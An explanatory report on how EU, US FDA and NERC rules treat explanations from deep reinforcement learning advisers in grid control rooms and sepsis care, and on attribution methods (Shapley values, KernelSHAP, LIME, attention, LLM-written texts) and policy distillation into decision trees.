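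Lawyers may disagree about how to interpret the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes them as a "narrow gateway" with several conditions, all of which a system must meet. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

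The law also exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. The exemption can cover a system that performs a preparatory task or improves work a person has already finished. A tool that checks the engineer's own switching plan might qualify. The adviser in the grid case probably would not, because its purpose is to influence which of three actions the engineer chooses. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

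### When clinical software is high-risk

Most clinical software comes under the Act through product safety law instead. It is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent check, called a third-party conformity assessment, before it goes on the market. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes the EU's Medical Devices Regulation among the relevant product laws.

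Under that regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher. Devices in these classes need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. A commercial version of the sepsis adviser in the patient case would therefore be high-risk. It would probably be in one of the top two classes, because a wrong dose can kill a patient.

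The exemption for systems with little influence on a decision applies only to those listed in Annex III. The provider of a sepsis adviser therefore cannot claim it by arguing that the doctor always has the final say, though the provider of a grid adviser could try the same argument about the operator.

Most systems in the research literature are outside the Act for now, because it exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, as well as development and testing before a product reaches the market. The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a developer cannot rely on it for a trial in a working control room or hospital ward.

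### Which duties apply, and when

| Duty | Grid adviser, if high-risk | Sepsis adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff knowledge of AI (Article 4) | Since 2 February 2025 | Since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties, including Articles 13, 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for systems already on the market or in service by then | Only after a significant design change | Only after a significant design change |
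| The same, if intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Article 4 already applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk, but the Omnibus weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with later updates, the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026. It covers quality management, and the others are still in development. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

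The rule for existing systems could delay the duties much longer. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a neural network counts as a significant change. This matters for grids, where a company may have to retrain a policy each time it builds a power line.

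The Commission may also narrow the requirements for clinical software before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. It can limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, but not Article 26.

### What Articles 13, 14 and 26 demand

Article 13 covers the information a provider gives the deployer. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe foreseeable risks, human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

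In the grid case, the instructions should at least explain what the values 41, 62 and 58 measure. They should also warn the company about conditions in which the policy performed badly in tests, such as a pattern of faults that was absent from its training. This information would help the engineer who approves the system and the people who train its users.

Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. The provider must design it so that they can:

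- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The Act calls the second of these problems automation bias and is particularly concerned with systems that give recommendations. It calls for operators to be aware of this bias, but does not require the provider to show experimentally that they reject bad advice. A warning in a training course might be enough, even if it did not help operators reject bad advice when a line was about to overload.

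Article 26, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, first requires deployers to take measures to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In an intensive care unit, that would mean a clinician who has time to consider a recommended dose and is free to reject it.

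Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. These logs would help investigators, but the Act does not say that they must record what the screen displayed or which alternatives the operator simulated.

### What the articles leave open about a single decision

None of the three articles clearly requires a system to explain each recommendation. Article 13 comes closest, requiring the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. On a narrow reading, a provider must describe such a feature if the system has one, but does not have to build one.

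A stricter reading starts from the general duty in the same article. An engineer who sees only the number 62 can hardly interpret the output, so the system would need to show her more. This reading fits the purpose of the article better, but no court has yet decided between the two readings.

Even the stricter reading leaves the form of the explanation open. The Act does not specify whether a doctor should see the measurements that mattered most, a comparison with giving more fluid, or the results of similar patients. It also does not require a specific test of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the system's decision. A provider could therefore offer a clear and plausible explanation that was wrong about the network, and the error could go undetected.

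### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but it applies to neither case. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers only decisions based on the output of high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

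Article 86 expressly excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that lost power because the engineer followed bad advice could not use it to demand an explanation. The engineer could not use it either, because it protects people affected by a decision rather than those who make it.

The patient in the sepsis case has no right under Article 86 for another reason. The software is high-risk because it is a medical device, and Annex III does not list treatment advice. The annex does list systems for triaging emergency patients, so a patient whom such a system placed low in the queue might have a claim. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the rules that class Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

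Data protection law may help the patient more. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not already give a right to an explanation. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would normally exclude a treatment that a doctor chose. But in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors almost always accepted the recommended dose.

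### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, whether clinical software counts as a medical device can depend on how well it explains its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must support a health professional and analyse medical information rather than images or certain signals. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

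The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this test in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which, unlike the statute, is not binding. The FDA expects a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs, logic, underlying data and validation. The professional should also learn about relevant facts in the individual case, such as missing measurements.

Urgent decisions generally fail the test, because a professional may not have time to review the reasoning. The sepsis patient needs treatment quickly, so the FDA would probably regard the adviser as a device however good its explanation was. The developer would then normally need FDA authorisation to sell it. Barata and colleagues' skin cancer system would also be a device, because it analyses images. Muyama and colleagues' anaemia system is more likely to be excluded, because its decisions are rarely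 urgent and a doctor can follow its sequence of tests.

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy would not cover the sepsis adviser, because a doctor could reasonably choose either more fluid or a vasopressor.

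### NERC and the grid control room

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. These standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and companies can be fined for breaking them. NERC has also published a white paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in real-time system operations, but it is not binding.

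Those standards regulate how companies operate the grid, whatever tools they use. Transmission operators must employ certified staff in their control rooms and assess the state of the system at least every 30 minutes. If a line exceeds its operating limit, they must act on a plan to bring it back within the limit. In an American version of the grid case, the company would have to meet these requirements whether or not the engineer followed the deep RL system's advice, and no standard would entitle her to an explanation of that advice.

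## How can a system show which measurements moved its decision?

The law lets the provider choose the form of an explanation. A common choice is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it moved the decision. In the grid case, the engineer might see these scores as two bars beside the advice to reconfigure the substation, a long one for line loading and a shorter one for the wind forecast. In the patient case, the doctor might see bars for blood pressure and for the fluid already given.

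Such bars are quick to read, which helps an engineer who has to decide by 14:08. They are harder to interpret than they look, because the scores depend on choices the screen usually doesn't show.

### The Shapley value

The method with the strongest theoretical basis comes from economics. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who produced it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can alone, so each gets a third of the credit, whatever its size.

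In an explanation, the inputs are the players, and the payoff is an output of the network, such as the probability of choosing an action. Suppose that in the grid case the system chooses the reconfiguration with a probability of 0.20 when its inputs are typical. The probability is 0.50 with only the real line loading, 0.30 with only the real wind forecast, and 0.80 with both. The two measurements together raise it by 0.60. To divide this rise, add the measurements in each possible order and average the results:

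| Order | Rise from loading | Rise from wind forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Loading first | 0.20 to 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.80 = 0.30 |
| Wind forecast first | 0.30 to 0.80 = 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The general formula does the same for any number of inputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

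Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *C* is any combination of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and *v*(*C*) is the output when only the inputs in *C* have their real values. The term in square brackets is the change in output when *i* is added to *C*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *C* come before *i*. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

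Shapley proved that only this rule has all of the following properties. The scores add up to the total change. Inputs that always make the same difference get the same score, and an input that never makes a difference gets zero. If two games are combined in some proportion, their scores combine in the same proportion. These properties make the division consistent, but they do not guarantee that *v*(*C*) measures something the operator cares about, which is the source of most difficulties with Shapley values.

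### Estimating the scores

The exact formula needs an output for every combination of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Beechey and colleagues calculated exact values for a small version of Minesweeper with 16 inputs, or 65,536 combinations, which they describe as about the feasible limit. The AI Clinician's 48 variables would require about 280 trillion combinations.

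KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, tries only a sample of combinations. It then looks for scores that fit the results: for each combination, the scores of the inputs in it should add up to the rise that they produce together. The method minimises the squared errors, giving each combination the weight

$$w(C) = \frac{|F|-1}{\binom{|F|}{|C|}\,|C|\,(|F|-|C|)}$$

and requires all the scores together to equal the full rise. Combinations with a single input, or with all inputs but one, get the largest weights because they show most clearly what one input does.

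The grid case has only two such combinations, with equal weights. Loading alone produces a rise of 0.30, and the wind forecast alone produces a rise of 0.10. Scores of 0.30 and 0.10 would fit both results perfectly, but they add up to 0.40 instead of the required 0.60. The best fit that meets this requirement adds 0.10 to each score, which gives 0.40 and 0.20, the exact Shapley values.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) also fits a simple model to a network's outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. Developers have to choose how far the copies spread and what counts as close, and the scores depend on both choices.

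Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. This can be misleading for a decisive measurement. If a vasopressor is almost certain at a pressure of 58 mmHg and equally certain at 57, the gradient is close to zero even though low pressure is the reason for the advice. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by moving gradually from a baseline input *x′* to the real input *x* and adding up the gradients on the way:

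$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *f* is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. These scores also add up to the difference between the two outputs.

Some networks contain an attention layer, which multiplies inputs by learned weights. Developers can display these weights without extra computation. But a weight shows emphasis at only one stage, and later layers can amplify or cancel it. The weight also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a measurement counted for or against the treatment.

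### The action, the result and the forecast

A classifier has one output to explain, but Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain in a reinforcement learning system: its behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and predictions of the outcome. A measurement can have a different score for each.

The scores of 0.40 and 0.20 explain behaviour because they divide up the probability of an action. Outcome scores measure how much total reward the system would lose if it made this one decision without a given measurement and then carried on as usual. The same researchers first proposed this calculation in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023).

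Suppose the system in the grid case cuts the wind farm's output, which has a value of 58, whenever it does not reconfigure the substation, which has a value of 62. With typical inputs, the expected value of its choice is 0.20 × 62 + 0.80 × 58, or 58.8. With both real measurements, it is 61.2. The measurements raise the probability of reconfiguring by 60 percentage points but the expected value by only 2.4 points, with 1.6 attributed to loading and 0.8 to wind. If the alternative were doing nothing, which has a value of 41, the same change in probability would raise the expected value by 12.6 points. The behaviour scores would be identical in both situations, so the engineer could not tell from them whether the measurements decided between two nearly equal actions or prevented a serious mistake.

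Scores for a prediction explain the system's estimate of the future, and they can have the opposite sign from scores for its action or the outcome. Beechey and colleagues show this with a small version of Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code. After a first guess, the player learned that one of two letters was in the right place. This clue had a positive score for the next guess and for the outcome because it ruled out some codes. Its score for the prediction was negative because two codes were still possible, whereas a different clue would have left only one.

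In the patient case, a blood pressure of 58 mmHg could likewise raise the probability that the system recommends a vasopressor and lower its estimate of the patient's chances. A doctor who sees a red bar labelled "blood pressure" needs to know which of these effects the bar shows.

Beechey and colleagues say that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often left this unclear, and that none of them explained outcomes. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining patterns in an agent's behaviour, notes that a measurement can strongly affect what happens next and still get an outcome score of zero if it does not help the agent choose. A forecast of how long the wind will last might not change which switch is best, but the engineer would want to see it when planning the rest of her shift. *BXRL* also adapts the method to any measurable pattern of behaviour. On a grid, that could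 be how often a policy switches lines, which is useful to know before approving the policy.

### How the scores can mislead

Line loading and wind are correlated in the grid case because strong wind drives the current through the line, so it is hard to say what the system would do if it knew only one of them. Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over the situations that usually accompany the known value. For example, if the forecast is for strong wind, the missing loading is probably high. Another approach fills in the missing loading from any moment in the data, as if loading and wind were independent.

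The choice of approach can change what a score means. Consider a second system that never uses the wind forecast. It reconfigures the substation with a probability of 0.20 at typical loading and 0.80 at the real loading. Because strong wind usually means high loading, we might expect a probability of, say, 0.60 if we knew only the forecast. The first approach averages the effect of learning the forecast before the loading is known (0.20 to 0.60, a change of 0.40) and after (0.80 to 0.80, no change), so wind scores 0.20. Loading scores 0.40. The original system has the same scores. An engineer who distrusted the forecast might therefore discount both systems' advice, even though correcting the forecast would change only the original system's advice.

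The second approach would correctly give wind a score of zero in that example. But it creates impossible situations, such as a gale while the line carries almost no power, or a patient with severe shock and the lactate level of a healthy person. A network's output may mean very little when its inputs are unlike anything in its training.

The scores also depend on the baseline, the "typical inputs" with which the present is compared. These could represent the average hour of the year or the average windy afternoon. If the system already reconfigures with a probability of 0.70 on windy afternoons, only 0.10 remains to explain, and the wind forecast may score zero because strong wind is normal on such afternoons. Either answer can be correct. *XRL-LLM* (2026), a study of voltage control on a simulated network, took its baseline from 50 states that an agent reached by acting at random, condensed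 into 15 representative ones. Its scores therefore measure what moved a decision away from the agent's average output over those states, and few engineers would have that comparison in mind.

Deciding what is typical is a further problem in hospitals. Beechey and colleagues average over the states a system would encounter under its own policy, but hospital records show only what happened under doctors' decisions. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents a faster method, FastSVERL, that can learn from such records. It trains one neural network to estimate the outputs when inputs are missing and another to predict the Shapley values for every state, so it does not have to start again with each decision. It can also update the scores as the policy changes. But the scores are estimates from the second network and have errors of their own.

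Sampling also causes instability. *XRL-LLM* used only 80 samples to explain each decision with 37 inputs, just over two per input, so a different random sample could rank the inputs differently. Developers can easily check this by repeating the calculation, and a screen should not rank two measurements whose order keeps changing.

### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

An engineer can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but plausibility is no evidence that the explanation reflects how the network reached its decision. High line loading is a sensible reason to reconfigure a substation whether or not it affected the network's decision. Testing an attribution requires changing the measurement and checking whether the decision changes.

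In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined saliency maps, which mark the parts of a video-game screen that most affect a deep RL agent's decision. Researchers often inferred an agent's strategy from these maps, but Atrey and colleagues found that such interpretations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They turned some of them into testable predictions, then changed objects in the game and checked whether the effects matched. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest ideas about an agent but should not serve as explanations by themselves.

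*XRL-LLM* applies a similar test to an agent that controls voltages on an electricity distribution network with 33 nodes, called buses. The agent is trained with PPO to keep voltages within 5 per cent of their nominal value. Its inputs are the 33 voltages and the settings of four devices, and its nine possible actions are to switch capacitor banks, adjust transformers or do nothing. KernelSHAP scores the inputs for each decision. The test then changes the demand at a bus with a high score to bring its voltage closer to normal, recalculates the whole network and checks whether the agent chooses a different action.

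Changing the three highest-scoring inputs, one at a time, altered the action in 52 per cent of cases under light load and 81 per cent under critical load. Under heavy load, changing only the highest-scoring input altered it in 89 per cent of cases. *XRL-LLM* concludes that attributions are most reliable when the grid is under the most stress.

That conclusion is too strong, because a change in demand at one bus alters voltages throughout the network, and the agent may have responded to a different voltage from the one KernelSHAP picked out. The study also does not report how often the action changes after an adjustment at a randomly chosen bus. On a critically loaded network, relief at almost any bus might be enough to change the action. Agreement between the predicted and observed order of importance was also lowest under critical load, at 0.71, compared with 0.86 under light and normal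 loads.

Recalculating the network at least keeps the test physically realistic. Replacing one voltage and leaving the rest unchanged would isolate that voltage's influence, but it would create a state that could not occur. KernelSHAP normally fills in missing inputs this way, so the scores are probably based on impossible states, even though the test avoids them.

A comparison of attribution methods is more informative, because each had to pass the same test:

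| Method | Action changed, all loads | Action changed, critical load | Quality of the resulting text (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 74% | 4.08 |
| LIME | 53% | 67% | 3.96 |
| Gradients | 46% | 50% | 3.72 |

KernelSHAP identified influential inputs more often than the other methods, but about a third of its attributions failed. No operator took part in the study. A language model wrote and graded the texts in the last column.

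*XRL-LLM* describes earlier work in which Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied a version of SHAP for neural networks to a deep RL system for emergency control of a transmission grid. They presented the SHAP scores only as numbers and did not check them in a physical simulation. The description mentions no test with operators.

### Retraining without a measurement

Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) rejected SHAP in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, arguing that its scores are unstable for reinforcement learning because policies depend on sequences of states and actions. They did not test this claim, and Beechey and colleagues show that Shapley values can be well defined for a policy's choice in a single state. Instability is a reason to check SHAP's estimates, but it does not rule out using the method.

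Butt and colleagues instead removed one input at a time, retrained the agents and compared their profits. The agents controlled a battery in an office building with solar panels in Karlsruhe, using data from three summer months. The best agent, which used the A2C algorithm, earned a cumulative reward of 568 with all inputs. It lost 294 without the battery's state of charge and earned only 31 without the electricity price.

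These results make sense, since an agent can hardly trade well without knowing how full a battery is or what power costs. Other results are stranger. Removing humidity cut the A2C agent's reward to 32.5, almost as low as removing the price did. The PPO agent's reward rose from 223 to 342 without humidity and fell to −9,237 without the demand forecast. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because training an RL agent twice can produce quite different policies and the table gives a single figure for each combination. Several training runs for each combination would show how much of the difference is chance.

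This method measures how useful an input is for learning, which can help a developer decide which sensors to connect. Even with more runs, it would not show an operator why the system had just made a particular recommendation, because retraining produces a new policy that may learn to get the same information from other inputs. Butt and colleagues left evaluation with people outside the scope of their study.

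### Attention in a sepsis system

*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) combines attention weights with written reasons. The system receives 30 measurements in four-hour blocks and chooses no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. It learned from two American databases of intensive care records, supplemented with synthetic patients. In one example, a plot shows the highest attention weights on mean arterial pressure during periods of low pressure, as a doctor would expect.

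But the attention weights belong to the RL network, which does not always make the decision. The system also includes two conventional prediction models. If either gives fluids or vasopressors a probability above a set threshold, the system recommends that treatment regardless of what the RL network chose. The attention plot would then explain a choice that the system had overruled.

This probably happens often with fluids. On its own, the RL network with attention chose fluids correctly only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the combined system. So most of the system's ability to recommend fluids must come from the conventional models, which the attention weights do not describe. The expert rules around many grid controllers raise the same issue.

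Kumar and colleagues report no test of whether changing a highly weighted measurement would change the recommendation, and no evaluation by clinicians.

### Explanations written by language models

Most operators would rather read a sentence than a list of scores, and a large language model can write that sentence in seconds. Whether the sentence is faithful to how the system made its decision depends first on the information the language model receives.

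*XRL-LLM* gives OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini all the voltages, the chosen action and the three inputs with the highest KernelSHAP scores, along with background on voltage limits, the devices and the network layout. The model then describes the situation, justifies the action, predicts its effect and suggests what to monitor. Over 30 scenarios, its texts scored 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.09 for sentences from a fixed template and 2.46 for the KernelSHAP scores alone. The gap was widest for how well an operator could act on the text, where GPT-4o-mini scored 4.29 and the template scored 2.35.

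In a separate test, including the background information raised the average score from 2.80 to 4.23. Adding more attributions did not always help. The accuracy score fell from 4.08 with three inputs to 3.60 with ten, perhaps because the language model's output included false connections between inputs that hardly mattered.

These scores come from GPT-4o-mini grading its own texts, so they are weak evidence of what an engineer would think. For example, one explanation in the paper attributes low voltage at Bus 17 to heavy load on a "downstream" branch and recommends switching on the capacitor bank at Bus 24. In the standard layout of this test network, Bus 17 is the last bus on the main line, so nothing is downstream of it. Bus 24 is at the end of a separate branch that leaves the main line near the substation, so a capacitor there would do little to raise the voltage at Bus 17. An engineer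 who knew the network would probably notice the mistake, but a new colleague might not. The language model may not have introduced it, because the paper also describes Bus 24 as downstream of Bus 17.

Good writing can also hide a weak attribution. The gradient attributions failed the faithfulness test more than half the time, but texts based on them scored 3.72, 0.36 below those based on KernelSHAP. The gradient texts also scored well above the template sentences, which used the more faithful KernelSHAP attributions, so a reader choosing between these two by quality of writing would pick the less faithful explanation.

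The sepsis system's texts have an even weaker connection to its decisions. Its language model receives the patient's condition, the recommended treatment and relevant passages of expert knowledge. Kumar and colleagues do not describe giving it the attention weights or any other information about how the system reached its recommendation. The resulting text may give sound medical reasons for the treatment, but it does not explain how the system chose it. If the network had recommended a vasopressor mainly because of how long the patient had been in intensive care, the text could still cite a blood pressure of 58 mmHg to justify it.

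One of the two sample texts gives low blood pressure and raised lactate as the reasons for recommending a vasopressor. As a check on their data, Kumar and colleagues also trained a tree-based model to predict the four treatments and ranked its inputs by importance. Blood oxygen and platelets came first. Ethnicity ranked above systolic blood pressure, and lactate was not among the leading inputs they listed. The ranking covers the whole data set, so it cannot show what moved a single recommendation. But a doctor would want to know if ethnicity had influenced one, and a language model that writes from medical knowledge alone would probably not mention it.

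The wording can vary as well, and an operator who gets two different explanations of the same recommendation may wonder which one is true. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. In *XRL-LLM*, the typical variation in quality between texts about the same scenario rose from 0.08 points at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.28 points at 1.0. Kumar and colleagues give their temperature as 4.7, which may be a misprint.

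A claim that explanations are faithful needs evidence beyond the model's accuracy. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) claims stable and faithful explanations for energy models, and reports 99 per cent accuracy for a fault-detection model. That accuracy measures how well the model finds faults, but a language model could still describe the fault-detection model's reasons wrongly.

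A direct test would be to swap the scores for loading and wind before giving them to the language model, then see whether the text changes and whether engineers notice the error. Neither *XRL-LLM* nor Kumar and colleagues report such a test. A plain sentence such as "Compared with an average hour, line loading added 0.40 to the probability of this action and the wind forecast added 0.20" is less pleasant to read, but for now it has the advantage that the engineer can see exactly what it claims and a developer can check it.

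## Can a neural policy be turned into rules an operator can read?

Unlike feature attribution, policy distillation is meant to produce a simpler model that operators can use alongside the neural network or in its place. Developers train this readable model, called the student or surrogate policy, to imitate the network, called the teacher. The student is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In the grid case, a very small tree might reconfigure the substation if the line's loading is above 0.95 and the forecast is for strong wind, and otherwise do nothing.

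An engineer can follow that rule without knowing anything about neural networks, but she still needs to know whether it would run the grid well and whether it describes what the network does.

### How distillation works

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the neural policy in a simulator.
2. Record each state and the action the policy chose there.
3. Fit a decision tree to the records. A standard algorithm tries many possible questions, keeps the one that best separates the recorded actions, and repeats this in each branch.
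4. Test the tree in closed loop, which means letting it control the simulator alone, so that each of its actions affects the next state.

The closed-loop test is necessary because a tree can copy most of an agent's decisions and still perform badly. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled a DQN agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of the agent's reward. Logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed with the agent less often (73.0 per cent) but earned almost twice the agent's reward. The agreement rate weights every difference equally, although some are harmless, some are improvements and a few cause a crash.

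### Why copying the teacher is not enough

Mistakes also lead to more mistakes. Suppose the teacher always reconfigures the substation before the line's loading reaches 1, so its records contain no overloaded lines. If the tree acts too late even once, it has to respond to an overload without having been trained on any.

DAGGER (dataset aggregation) fills this gap. As *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains, the algorithm repeatedly runs the current student, labels each new state with the teacher's action, adds these examples to the earlier data and trains the student again. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the student's own mistakes create. This works for a power grid because developers can run the student in a simulator. In a hospital, they can run the network on any patient in the records, but they cannot observe how that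 patient would have responded to the student's doses.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also concentrates on the states where a mistake could cost most. It picks states for training with a probability proportional to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the value of following the teacher from state *s*, and the second term is the value of the worst available action. In the grid case, the weight is 62 − 41, or 21. In a quiet hour when the three actions are worth 62, 61 and 60, the weight is only 2, so the tree would see the first state about ten times as often. The formula assumes the worst possible mistake. Choosing the wind farm instead of the substation would cost only 4 points, but the state still gets a weight of 21.

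When the teacher policy does not estimate action values, as with many PPO agents, VIPER uses the logarithms of the action probabilities instead. These show how likely the teacher is to choose each action, but not how much harm a different action would do.

In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions together) that matched the teacher's perfect score of 21. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. A VIPER tree with only 127 nodes, about a sixth of the size, scored 20. A grid operator might reasonably prefer a smaller tree if the slightly worse performance did not lead to a blackout.

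Developers can also repair a tree by hand. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used formal verification to find a starting position from which it could lose, and fixed the problem by adding one question at the top of the tree.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports that VIPER's trees also perform poorly when a tree cannot approximate the teacher well.

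### A tree for a 14-substation grid

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) tested distillation on a Grid2Op version of the 14-substation test grid, with 219 possible actions. They trained a PPO teacher for 200,000 steps, skipping calm periods, then recorded its behaviour only in stressed states, with at least one line loaded above 0.85. For each state, they sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different actions. They used plain imitation, without the extra rounds of DAGGER or VIPER.

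They limited the tree to 100 leaves, the end points that each give an action. The finished tree used all 100, with up to 18 questions on the way to a leaf. In test states, it matched the teacher's first choice 78.3 per cent of the time and one of its top three choices 99.9 per cent of the time. They also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 separate trees. All the controllers then ran the grid in 100 new episodes of up to three weeks:

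| Controller | Episodes lasting one week | Episodes lasting three weeks | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 26 | 3 | 5.5 days |
| PPO teacher | 72 | 37 | 13.5 days |
| Decision tree | 85 | 59 | 16.4 days |
| Random forest | 85 | 59 | 16.4 days |

The tree did better than the network it imitated, and the forest, with 190,628 nodes, did no better than the tree. But the network itself was not strong. Zetto and colleagues trained one of their agents for about 200 times as many steps, and this network's choices were still about as random at the end of training as an even choice among four actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree did better because it always made the same choice in the same state, whereas the network sometimes picked a poor action by chance. Running the network so that it always takes its most probable action would show how much of the improvement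 came from removing this randomness.

The task may also have been simpler than one would expect from 219 actions. Two actions, which reconfigure substations 8 and 3, dominated the teacher's choices. One branch near the top of the tree covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and predicts the same reconfiguration of substation 8 for every one. Perhaps this small grid has one or two favourable configurations, and the tree mostly moves the grid into them. A controller that did only that would be a useful comparison, because a large national grid is unlikely to be so simple.

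The results are far from good enough for a control room. The tree failed to complete 41 of the 100 episodes. In one episode it did complete, it briefly pushed a line's loading above 1.2. Grid2Op allows short overloads, but an engineer would want to know about this one, and it doesn't show up in the average reward or the survival time. Dmitruka and Freivalds say that real use would need strict limits on actions, checks for possible faults and a conservative fallback for unfamiliar situations.

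### Explaining the network or replacing it

Dmitruka and Freivalds also compared the inputs the controllers used by measuring permutation importance, a kind of feature attribution that shuffles one input at a time and checks how much the output changes. The teacher relied mainly on line loadings, especially that of line 11, while the tree relied mainly on topology. The tree first checks which busbar a particular grid element is connected to.

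The tree is therefore a poor explanation of the teacher. Suppose a faulty sensor overstates the loading on line 11, and the teacher recommends a switching action because of it. If the screen used the tree to explain this advice, it would give the position of a busbar connection as the reason. The engineer could confirm that the position was correct and never suspect the sensor. The tree also disagrees with the teacher's first choice in about a fifth of the test states, where it would give reasons for a different action.

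These problems disappear if the tree replaces the network. The advice is then based on the tree's tests, which the engineer can check against her display. She may also find them easier to discuss, since engineers think about switching in terms of which element is on which busbar. But the rules may work badly when the same topology occurs with different power flows. They also don't show why the action should relieve the line, so she still needs a simulation of its effects.

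Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had described the general problem years earlier in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A surrogate can match a model's predictions while using completely different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

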